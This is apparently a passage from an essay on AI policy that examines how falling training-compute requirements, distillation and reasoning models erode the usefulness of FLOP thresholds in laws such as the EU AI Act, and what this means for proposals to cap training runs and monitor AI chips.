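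Chess has shown that intuition about how much computing a task needs is a poor substitute for proof. Christiano has pointed out that a program can beat any human at chess with much less computing power than an insect's brain. By Byrnes's rough figures, such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano expects science to make better use of a human brain than chess does, but says it isn't clear how much better.

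### Laws that count FLOP

Some laws use training computation to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI set one of 10^26. Such rules are easy to apply because a developer can estimate training computation before training starts. But a fixed threshold misses more of the models with a given ability as the computation needed for that ability falls.

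The table shows how long it would take for the compute needed to train an ability to fall below each threshold, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run.

| Fall in computing needed each year | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (data and model size fixed) | 3.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 11 months | 2.2 years |
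| 10 times | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times (catching up) | 5 months | 1 year |

The computing needed for a given ability can fall faster than that. If GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's computing, its training took about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. The computing needed for similar ability would then have fallen to the threshold within about a month of Grok 4's release.

Distillation could also take a model below a threshold. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and distilled it as efficiently as DistilBERT, training the smaller model would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether a law covered the smaller model would depend on whether it also counted the larger model's training. Training thresholds also don't account for ability gained by letting a model reason for longer when it runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance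 as much as using about ten times the training computation would have.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers what this means for governments that may one day want to stop the development of more dangerous AI. He proposes banning training runs above a threshold and monitoring all large groups of AI chips. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips, which is more expensive and more intrusive. He therefore thinks they would also have to restrict research into better algorithms.

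The finding about large-scale gains is somewhat encouraging for governments. If most improvement in algorithms depends on ever larger training runs, a limit on computing would also slow that improvement, and the thresholds would stay useful for longer.

They would be of little use against the kind of AI that Byrnes expects. Twenty years of learning at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 160 times below the EU's threshold. A thousand gaming cards running at full capacity could do that much computing in about nine days. Barnett accepts that controlling computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then have to control the research itself, which *Foom & Doom 1* dismisses as too unlikely to be worth discussing, because the research consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results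 online.
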